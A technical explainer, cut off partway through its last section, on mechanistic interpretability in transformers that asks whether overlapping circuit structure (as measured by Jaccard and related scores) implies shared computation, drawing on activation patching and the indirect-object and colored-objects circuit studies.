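# Does matching circuit structure imply matching computation in neural networks?

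## What is a circuit, and in what senses can two circuits match?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Most of their work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One of the field's basic units of explanation is the circuit, a subgraph of a network's components and connections that suffices for most of the network's performance on a given task, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence or making a verb agree with its subject.

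Researchers often compare two circuits, which may come from one model on two tasks, from one task with different kinds of input, or from two separately trained models. What a circuit includes and leaves out about a network determines how far they can infer the same algorithm from many shared parts, or different algorithms from different parts.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer typically holds several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each head or MLP block computes an output from the vector and adds that output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical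 Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and everything one component passes to another goes through it.

Components change the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any layer the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all components before that layer. This lets us draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge from A to B means that B reads A's output by multiplying it by a learned matrix. Since the sum contains every earlier output, each component has an edge to every component downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

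Dividing a model into heads and MLP blocks is one of several options. Some researchers give each token position its own node, or use single neurons as nodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes circuits whose nodes are features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept a person can recognise. Two circuits can be compared for overlap only if they divide the model in the same way, because otherwise they have no common list of parts.

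An attention head's behaviour comes down to two matrices. Call the position where the head is working the destination, d, and a position it may draw information from the source, s. Write x(d) and x(s) for the residual-stream vectors at those positions. Up to a constant scaling, the head gives the pair the score

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ · QK · x(s)

where QK is the product of the head's learned query and key matrices. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the available sources into attention weights that add up to 1. The OV matrix, the product of the head's output and value matrices, then determines what the head writes: the head multiplies each x(s) by OV, weights the results by attention, and adds the total to the residual stream at d. QK sets where the head attends, OV sets what it writes when it attends there, and the two are separate pieces of machinery.

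Training fixes both matrices, but the vectors on either side of QK contain everything that earlier components wrote and change with every prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore split x(d) and x(s) into the contributions of individual earlier components, split QK into the separate directions it responds to, and search for the few pieces whose removal would make the head stop attending where it does. They call each of these pieces a signal. An edge in an ordinary circuit diagram shows only that one component reads from another, not which signal passes between them, and this causes much of the difficulty in comparing circuits.

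### Swapping activations

Researchers find out which components matter for a task by intervening on them, usually with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure takes three runs.

1. In the clean run the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter stores the activations, meaning the outputs of its components.
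2. In the corrupted run the model processes a prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", where the answer is "Paris". The experimenter stores those activations as well.
3. In the patched run the experimenter feeds in one of the two prompts again, overwrites a chosen activation with its stored value from the other run, lets everything downstream recompute, and checks how far the output has moved between "Rome" and "Paris".

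Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the output needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one doesn't break it. A finer variant called path patching replaces the value on a single edge, so only one later component receives the new value.

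A patch reveals only the components whose activity differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This picks out the components that track which politician is named, but misses those that make the answer a country, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs.

Activation patching is also called interchange intervention in work on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The experimenter starts with a proposed algorithm and an alignment map, which assigns network activations to the algorithm's variables. They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base with one variable set to the value it would have on the source. They then run the network on the base, replacing the activations assigned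 to that variable with their values on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The experimenter can test every pair of inputs in a small system but has to use a random sample in a large one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units, one computing 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and the other 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. It outputs "true" when the hidden units sum to more than 1, which correctly computes logical AND for all four input pairs. In the proposed algorithm, the first hidden unit stands for x₁, the second stands for x₂, and the output is true if both are 1.

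With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first hidden unit gives different answers in the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, x₁ becomes 1 while x₂ is still 1, so the prediction is "true". In the network, the first unit becomes 0.45 and the second stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources and two units) fail in this way, giving an IIA of 81.25%. They fail because each hidden unit carries a little of the other input, and the sum passes the network's threshold only with those small contributions. A single training step on one of the failed swaps raised IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

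### Searching for circuits automatically

A model can have tens of thousands of edges, so researchers use algorithms to search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. It replaces the activation on each edge with its corrupted value and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a set threshold. On the Greater-Than task (finishing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. In one case, Conmy and colleagues found that the result depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges instead of testing them one by one. It multiplies the difference between an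 edge's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the loss, which estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. The slope at a single point can be zero even when the full change from clean to corrupted has a large effect, so Hanna and colleagues average the slope over several points between the two inputs. This version is called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients". The circuit then consists of high-scoring edges, up to a size the researcher chooses.

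Whichever way the edges come out, the circuit has to pass a test of faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, that is, replaced by uninformative values. Hanna and colleagues use corrupted activations as the replacement and put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean inputs, and b′ is the full model's performance on corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means the circuit recovers all of the behaviour. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the behaviour.

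### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small that is probably the most closely studied in a language model. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. The average margin was 3.56 in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

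A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues matched this procedure to three main groups of attention heads. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend back to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) are active at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John" and copy that information to the end position, where it enters the queries of the third group, the name-mover heads. This steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

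The evidence that name movers copy names comes from their weights. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through a name mover's OV matrix and on to the output, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the additional classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, provide the same information about the repeated name by another route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Eight backup name movers contribute little while the regular ones are working. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they disabled all the regular name movers at once, but the logit margin fell by only 5% because the backups compensated.

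To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin, which is a good but incomplete match. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### Same parts, same outputs, same steps

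Two circuits can match in their parts, outputs or intermediate steps, and people use "same" for all three.

Structural overlap is the degree to which two circuits contain the same nodes or edges. It is easy to compute from lists of their components, which is probably one reason it is popular.

Functional equivalence means that the circuits give the same outputs on the inputs considered. The IOI study shows how little this can establish. Besides their 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues built a smaller version without the backup and negative name movers. Its average margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the circuit they proposed, so on outputs alone the smaller version was the better match. It did worse when they knocked out groups of heads, because it lacked the backups that still operated in the full model.

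Two circuits run the same algorithm only if they pass through corresponding intermediate steps. Matching outputs don't guarantee this, since the small AND network above got every answer right but failed six of 32 swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr to place the algorithm at a level between a network's low-level detail (its weights and activations) and its input-output behaviour.

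A comparison of two computations has to state its level of description, because they can match under one correct description and differ under another. Suppose the duplicate-token heads supplied the position of the first "John" on one prompt, and the induction heads supplied it on another. Both computations find the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other name. But they differ in which token the heads attend to, since the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and the induction heads attend to the token *after* it.

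It also matters whether the circuits come from one model or two. If two tasks use the same head in one model, its QK and OV matrices are identical in both circuits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data. Elhage and colleagues note that one can also rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Two models could therefore compute the same thing in the same way and still have different values for nearly every weight. To measure overlap between models, researchers first have to decide which parts count as the same.

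### A unit that computes both AND and OR

Even within one model, the same head with the same weights can do different things. A very small example shows why.

Suppose a unit fires when x₁ + x₂ + c exceeds 1.5, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and c is a contribution from another component.

| x₁ | x₂ | Fires when c = 0 | Fires when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
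| 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The unit computes AND when c = 0 and OR when c = 1. The weights, threshold and connections are the same in both columns, but the outputs differ on half of the possible inputs.

Suppose that c is always 0 on the prompts of one task and always 1 on the prompts of another. A researcher who looks for a circuit in each task by patching between prompts of that task will miss c, because it has the same value in the clean and corrupted runs. Given prompts that cover all four combinations of inputs, both searches should return the same unit with the same two incoming edges, so the circuits overlap completely. Other experiments would show that the unit computes AND in the first task and OR in the second. Setting c to zero turns the OR unit into an AND unit, and so does patching in c from a prompt of the other task. The researcher could also leave c unchanged,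 use (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, and replace only x₁ with its corrupted value. The unit then stops firing in the AND case but keeps firing in the OR case.

Two circuits can use the same attention heads but pass different signals between them, because the vectors that enter a head's score are sums over the outputs of everything upstream. Franco and colleagues report something similar for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in several languages, where the model reuses components but the signals between them are often specific to the language.

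One of the two claims to test is that shared structure implies shared computation. A common way of grading circuit-discovery methods relies on this claim. Hanna and colleagues observe that a method is considered successful if its circuit overlaps heavily with one that people found by hand. The AND/OR unit is a counterexample, so shared structure does not logically guarantee shared computation. The claim could still be a decent rule of thumb for trained networks, but only experiments can settle whether it is.

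The other claim is that different structure implies different computation. It is the converse of the first claim, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common assumption in the field and tests it. A toy case from Wang and colleagues also counts against it. They imagine a model with two identical chains of components running side by side, whose output needs only one of them to succeed. Either chain is a faithful circuit by itself, and the two compute the same thing with no components in common. Real networks are unlikely to contain perfect duplicates, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small come fairly close, since four of the eight behave much like regular name movers even when nothing has been knocked out.

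## What does an overlap score tell us?

To check whether two circuits share their structure, researchers usually list the parts of each, count the parts that appear on both lists, and turn the count into a score. There are several ways to calculate the score, and the same pair of circuits can get 25% on one and 100% on another.

### Jaccard similarity, recall and the overlap coefficient

Call the circuits A and B, and write |A| for the number of parts in A. The parts can be nodes or edges.

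- Jaccard similarity, or intersection over union, is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits together: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
- Recall is the fraction of one circuit that the other contains. A's recall of B is |A ∩ B| / |B|, and B's recall of A is |A ∩ B| / |A|.
- The overlap coefficient divides the shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit: |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|). It always equals the larger of the two recalls.

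Suppose circuit A has 100 edges, circuit B has 400, and B contains all of A. The two circuits have 400 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 100/400, or 0.25, while their overlap coefficient is 1.0. Two circuits of 400 edges each that share 160 have 640 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 160/640, which is also 0.25.

| Sizes of A and B | Shared edges | Jaccard | A's recall of B | B's recall of A | Overlap coefficient |
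|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 and 400 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Jaccard similarity can give the same score to a pair in which one circuit sits inside the other and a pair in which each circuit lacks more than half of the other's edges. The score also can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. This matters because researchers often grow each circuit until it reaches a fixed faithfulness, such as 85%, and some tasks need far more edges than others to reach it.

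Jaccard scores also make the overlap between circuits look smaller than it is. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only 0.33, and they have to share two thirds to score 0.5.

Node scores and edge scores can differ because two circuits can contain the same nodes but connect them differently. For example, if a and b are early heads and c and d are later heads, a circuit with the edges a→c and b→d has a node similarity of 1 and an edge similarity of 0 with a circuit that has the edges a→d and b→c. The gap is smaller in real circuits. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, every pair had a node similarity of at least about 0.25, but the edge similarity was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

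### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits picked at random will also share some parts. If A and B are random circuits in a graph with N edges, each edge of B has a |A|/N chance of being in A, so the expected number of shared edges is |A| × |B| / N. Two random 300-edge circuits in a 1,000-edge graph share about 90 edges out of 510 distinct ones, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18. Chance overlap is much lower for sparse circuits. Two random circuits with 650 edges each, 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small, would share about 13 edges and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.01.

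The chance of sharing exactly k edges follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

P(k) = C(|B|, k) · C(N − |B|, |A| − k) / C(N, |A|)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities for k and all larger values gives a significance test, which Hanna and colleagues apply to both nodes and edges. Passing this test doesn't require much overlap. In the 1,000-edge graph, two random circuits would share 106 or more edges about one time in a hundred, yet sharing 106 raises the similarity only from 0.18 to 0.21.

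A bigger problem is that real circuits differ greatly from random draws. They have to connect the input to the output, and some components appear in almost all of them, whatever the task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the components of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, on individual prompts. On addition problems, the top 10% of components consisted on average of all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads. Two random sets of 70 components would share about seven and score 0.05. If both sets had to include every MLP block and only their 42 heads were random, they would share about 31 components and score 0.28, without having anything task-specific in common.

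The effect is more extreme in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 MLP blocks. Its circuits in the same study had about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a similarity of at least 0.85. Li and Subramani report average similarities between tasks of 0.83 for the base version and 0.88 for the instruction-tuned version, both close to that minimum.

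### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They studied six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of a school science test. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then set these components to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on the circuit's own task and on the other five.

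If circuits were specific, removing a task's own circuit should hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit. With EAP-IG as the search method, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. This test set the removed activations to zero, which is an unnatural value for many activations, so Li and Subramani repeated it with average activations instead. The difference was still only 1.6 points.

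The overlap explains this result. Circuits for different tasks had an average node similarity of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge and putting tokens into a useful form, but they did not analyse what the blocks compute.

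Addition is a partial exception. Removing only the components that addition did not share with the comparison task reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So a circuit can contain a task-specific part that a whole-circuit comparison does not reveal.

When the model was divided more finely, into single MLP neurons, circuits barely overlapped between tasks, except for the two halves of the science test. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on it by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did. But these circuits also varied widely between prompts for the same task. Neurons that recurred on at least half the prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for whole components. Whether two tasks appear to share structure therefore depends a great deal on how finely the model is divided.

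Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. One of those studies found 78% of attention heads in common between indirect object identification (IOI) and a task about coloured objects. The shared components might instead be ones that nearly every task needs. A similarity of 0.56 means little until we know how similar the circuits for unrelated tasks are in the same model.

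### Does overlap predict transfer?

Transfer is a more direct test than counting shared components. The experimenter runs one task's circuit on another task's prompts, with everything outside the circuit ablated, and measures faithfulness. If overlap were a good guide to shared computation, circuits with high overlap would at least be able to do each other's tasks.

Even within a single task, a high overlap score can be misleading. Hanna and colleagues used the automatic method EAP to search for the circuits that people had found by hand for IOI and Greater-Than. For each task, they picked the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual one. The Greater-Than circuit was 51% faithful, but the IOI circuit was 0% faithful, meaning it reproduced none of the behaviour.

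Results on a third task, subject-verb agreement, suggest how this can happen. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more than the EAP-IG circuit did with a circuit found by direct patching, but the EAP circuit was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Without that edge, most of the circuit receives corrupted input, but an overlap score gives it the same weight as each of the hundreds of other edges.

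Overlap looked more useful across tasks. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness for each of nine tasks and ran every circuit on every other task. Faithfulness on the other tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with node similarity and 0.83 with edge similarity. Much of this correlation probably comes from pairs of tasks at the extremes. Most pairs had little overlap and near-zero transfer, and the researchers had added close variants, such as Greater-Than with prices instead of years, so that some pairs would transfer.

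In the middle of the range, overlap was a poor guide to how well one task's circuit would work on another. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for hypernymy (naming the category that something belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds) had a node similarity of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar score, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

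Part of the asymmetry arises because the hypernymy circuit is much larger than most of the others. Recall accounts for size and is directional, so Hanna and colleagues tried it as a predictor. It captured the wide reach of the hypernymy circuit but overstated the similarity of some pairs, including hypernymy and Greater-Than.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a larger test with circuits of equal size. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names while keeping the task the same. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists what is in each of several boxes and the model must output the contents of one. For each variant's circuit, they took the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. This gave 136 pairs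 of variants across three models, and they tested transfer in both directions for each pair.

| Transfer between the two variants | Number of pairs | Median edge Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Fails in both directions | 7 | 0.45 |

Two random circuits of this size would score about 0.03, so all three groups are far above chance. But the score doesn't distinguish the pairs that transfer both ways from those that transfer only one way. Recall and the overlap coefficient wouldn't either, because two circuits of the same size each contain the same fraction of the other, which makes all of these scores identical in both directions. The number of shared edges therefore can't explain why transfer worked in one direction and failed in the other.

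The lower median for complete failure comes from only seven pairs, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. Rai and colleagues also counted a transfer as failed whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded an estimate of the noise, so some of the one-way pairs may involve modest losses. Other losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Here overlap did follow transfer, as both fell with the distance between boxes. Edge similarity was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring boxes and 0.41 for the first and last. Overlap may be more useful for ordering a series of closely related prompts than for judging a single pair.

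Overlap and transfer can also group tasks differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether language models keep the form of language separate from its use, as some neuroscientists think the brain does. It compared ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks were formal, such as verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented noun, and five were functional, such as IOI and recalling a country's capital.

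The median edge similarity between tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, a small difference. Some of these scores were bound to be low because the circuits differ in size. The verb-agreement circuit had 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the coloured-objects circuit had 3.00%, so they would score only about 0.24 even if the larger contained the smaller. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, three formal tasks grouped with Greater-Than, and hypernymy, which they class as formal, grouped with IOI and two other functional tasks.

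When the researchers clustered tasks by transfer, all five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional ones. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on the direction. These values are all low, as most circuits did badly on most other tasks. Still, the grouping was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole nodes or single neurons, and overlap showed no such grouping at either level.

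Every circuit in this 2025 study contained all of its model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Removing everything common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10 and left the pattern unchanged, so the backbone probably doesn't explain why overlap and transfer disagree. A more plausible explanation is that overlap gives every edge the same weight, while transfer depends most on the edges with large effects. The researchers tried weighting edges by their estimated effects in pilot experiments, but every pair of circuits then scored nearly the same. EAP-IG is better at ranking edges than at estimating their effects.

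### Transfer without a shared algorithm

Transfer scores can also mislead. For example, one circuit can score well on two tasks even when the circuits found separately for each task don't transfer to the other. Rai and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than having no circuit at all, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The researchers then ran one search on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the specialised circuits on their own tasks.

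The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it included the important parts of both specialised circuits, not because it used a common method. It was the same size as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of them, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Transfer to a second task therefore shows that a circuit contains enough machinery for that task, but this machinery may differ from what it uses for the first.

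Even perfect transfer between identical circuits doesn't show that two tasks use the same algorithm. For example, the AND/OR unit has the same circuit in both of its tasks, but a contribution from outside the circuit switches it between AND and OR. If the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit with values from the target task's corrupted prompts, that contribution keeps its usual value for the task. The circuit then transfers perfectly in both directions, although it computes a different function in each task.

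Failed transfer is also ambiguous. It shows that the second task needs something outside the circuit, but that could be a new step or just a different head performing a step the first task also uses.

### Noise in the score

An overlap score compares two estimated circuits, each of which would have come out somewhat differently on other data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They searched for IOI, verb agreement and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To simulate drawing new data, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran the whole search each time.

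Circuits found on resampled data had an average edge similarity of 0.56, even though the model, task and method were the same. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling may have given the least stable circuits because it leaves out over a third of the original examples on average, which makes the dataset effectively smaller.

Much of the noise comes from the prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, and with EAP's quick estimates it often exceeded the average. Edges near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit depending on which prompts the dataset contains.

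The search settings matter too. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some reasonable choices produced circuits with a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.09 to the most typical one. These scores are less dramatic than they sound because the circuits were tiny. The score of 0.07 comes from comparing a circuit of nine edges with one of six, which shared one edge.

Many of these circuits were also poor models of the network. After resampling, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Circuits that recover 85% or more of the behaviour might be more stable, and Méloux and colleagues note that a core of important edges could stay the same while less important ones change. So other studies can't reuse the 0.56 figure and have to measure their own noise.

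The search method can affect an overlap score more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a modified version of the gradient. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average node similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. It therefore makes little sense to compare overlap scores from papers that used different search methods.

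### Reading a high score and a low score

An overlap score is informative when compared with two others from the same model, obtained with the same search method and circuits of about the same size. These are the typical score between unrelated tasks and the score between repeated searches on the same task. Suppose two tasks score 0.5. If unrelated tasks score 0.45 and repeated searches score 0.55, we have learned almost nothing. If those scores are instead 0.1 and 0.8, the two tasks clearly share many components beyond those that every task uses.

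A high score in this second situation is evidence that the same parts of the model matter for both tasks. Transfer is also more likely, though the one-way results show that a moderately high score doesn't reliably predict it. Finding out whether the shared parts take the same steps requires examining what they read and write on each task.

A low score may reflect a difference in circuit size, since a small circuit inside a large one gets a low Jaccard score but a perfect overlap coefficient. It may also reflect variation in the search, if repeated searches on one task agree no better than searches on the two different tasks. If repeated searches do agree better and the circuits are of similar size, the two tasks probably rely on different components. In GPT-2 small, circuits with very little overlap generally failed on each other's tasks. But different components can still carry out the same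 steps, as the regular name movers and some of their backups do.

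## When have shared heads done the same job?

The habit of inferring a shared algorithm from shared heads comes largely from two studies, one from 2023 and one from 2024. Both reported high overlap, but they also checked what the shared heads were doing. The 2023 study also used the circuit for one task to predict how the model would respond to an intervention on another.

### From names to colours

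Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a circuit found on one task helps explain how a model does others. They argue that if a model handled every task differently, having a circuit for each would be no more useful than having the whole model. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of one. Each prompt starts with a solved example to show the form of the answer.

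GPT-2 small did badly at this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours listed, but it gave the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers knew the task from earlier work and picked it because, like IOI, it requires choosing one item from several candidates in the prompt.

They traced both circuits with path patching, working backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and then for heads that supply the second group with information.

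| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated name | Mostly the same heads find the repeated object |
| Steer the last heads | Three inhibition heads mark the repeated name as one to avoid | Three content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Write the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover head lowers the score of the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour, and the negative mover head does very little |

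When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, 25 of which were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The reported 78% overlap is therefore a Jaccard similarity. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

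Besides this structural evidence, Merullo and colleagues examined the roles of the shared heads. On both tasks, the more attention a mover head paid to a candidate word, the more it raised that word's score. The important heads at the first stage also behaved like duplicate-token or induction heads on random repeated text. The evidence for the content gatherers is causal. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for picking one of the three colours. Stopping random heads in the same layers from attending to the question left accuracy at 49.9%.

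In both tasks, the model finds a repetition, uses it to choose a candidate, and copies that candidate. The algorithms are the same at this level of detail, but in IOI the repeated word is the one to avoid, while in Colored Objects it points to the answer. A variable for "the position to suppress" describes a real step in IOI, but the unmodified model does not use such a step effectively in Colored Objects.

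### Supplying the missing step

The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects but did not help. They attended to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the model's margin by 1–3%. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token, which often means a head is idle.

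In the IOI circuit, inhibition heads steer mover heads away from the tokens that the inhibition heads attend to. If they work the same way on colours, making them attend to the wrong colours should turn the mover heads away from those colours and improve the answers. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours.

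| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. The mover heads also changed as predicted. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the other heads, those with the largest direct effect on the answer before the intervention tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69).

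This is stronger evidence than the overlap because the prediction could have failed. The mover heads might have responded to inhibition only when choosing between names, and the list of shared heads would have been the same. The IOI circuit also made it possible to predict which heads would change and in which direction, so the support doesn't rest on accuracy alone.

Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed, though. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours makes them less likely. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because they act mainly through the mover heads. One of them also affects the output directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

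The experimenters also had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. So the 93.7% shows what the model can do when someone supplies a step it normally gets wrong. The link from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as it does for names, but the model doesn't normally use it to solve Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, act before the content gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, have finished supplying the information about which object the question refers to.

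### Overlap with other tasks and in larger models

To find out whether 78% was unusual, Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium. The Greater-Than circuit had 18 components and shared three of them with IOI and four with Colored Objects. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components and shared four of them with both.

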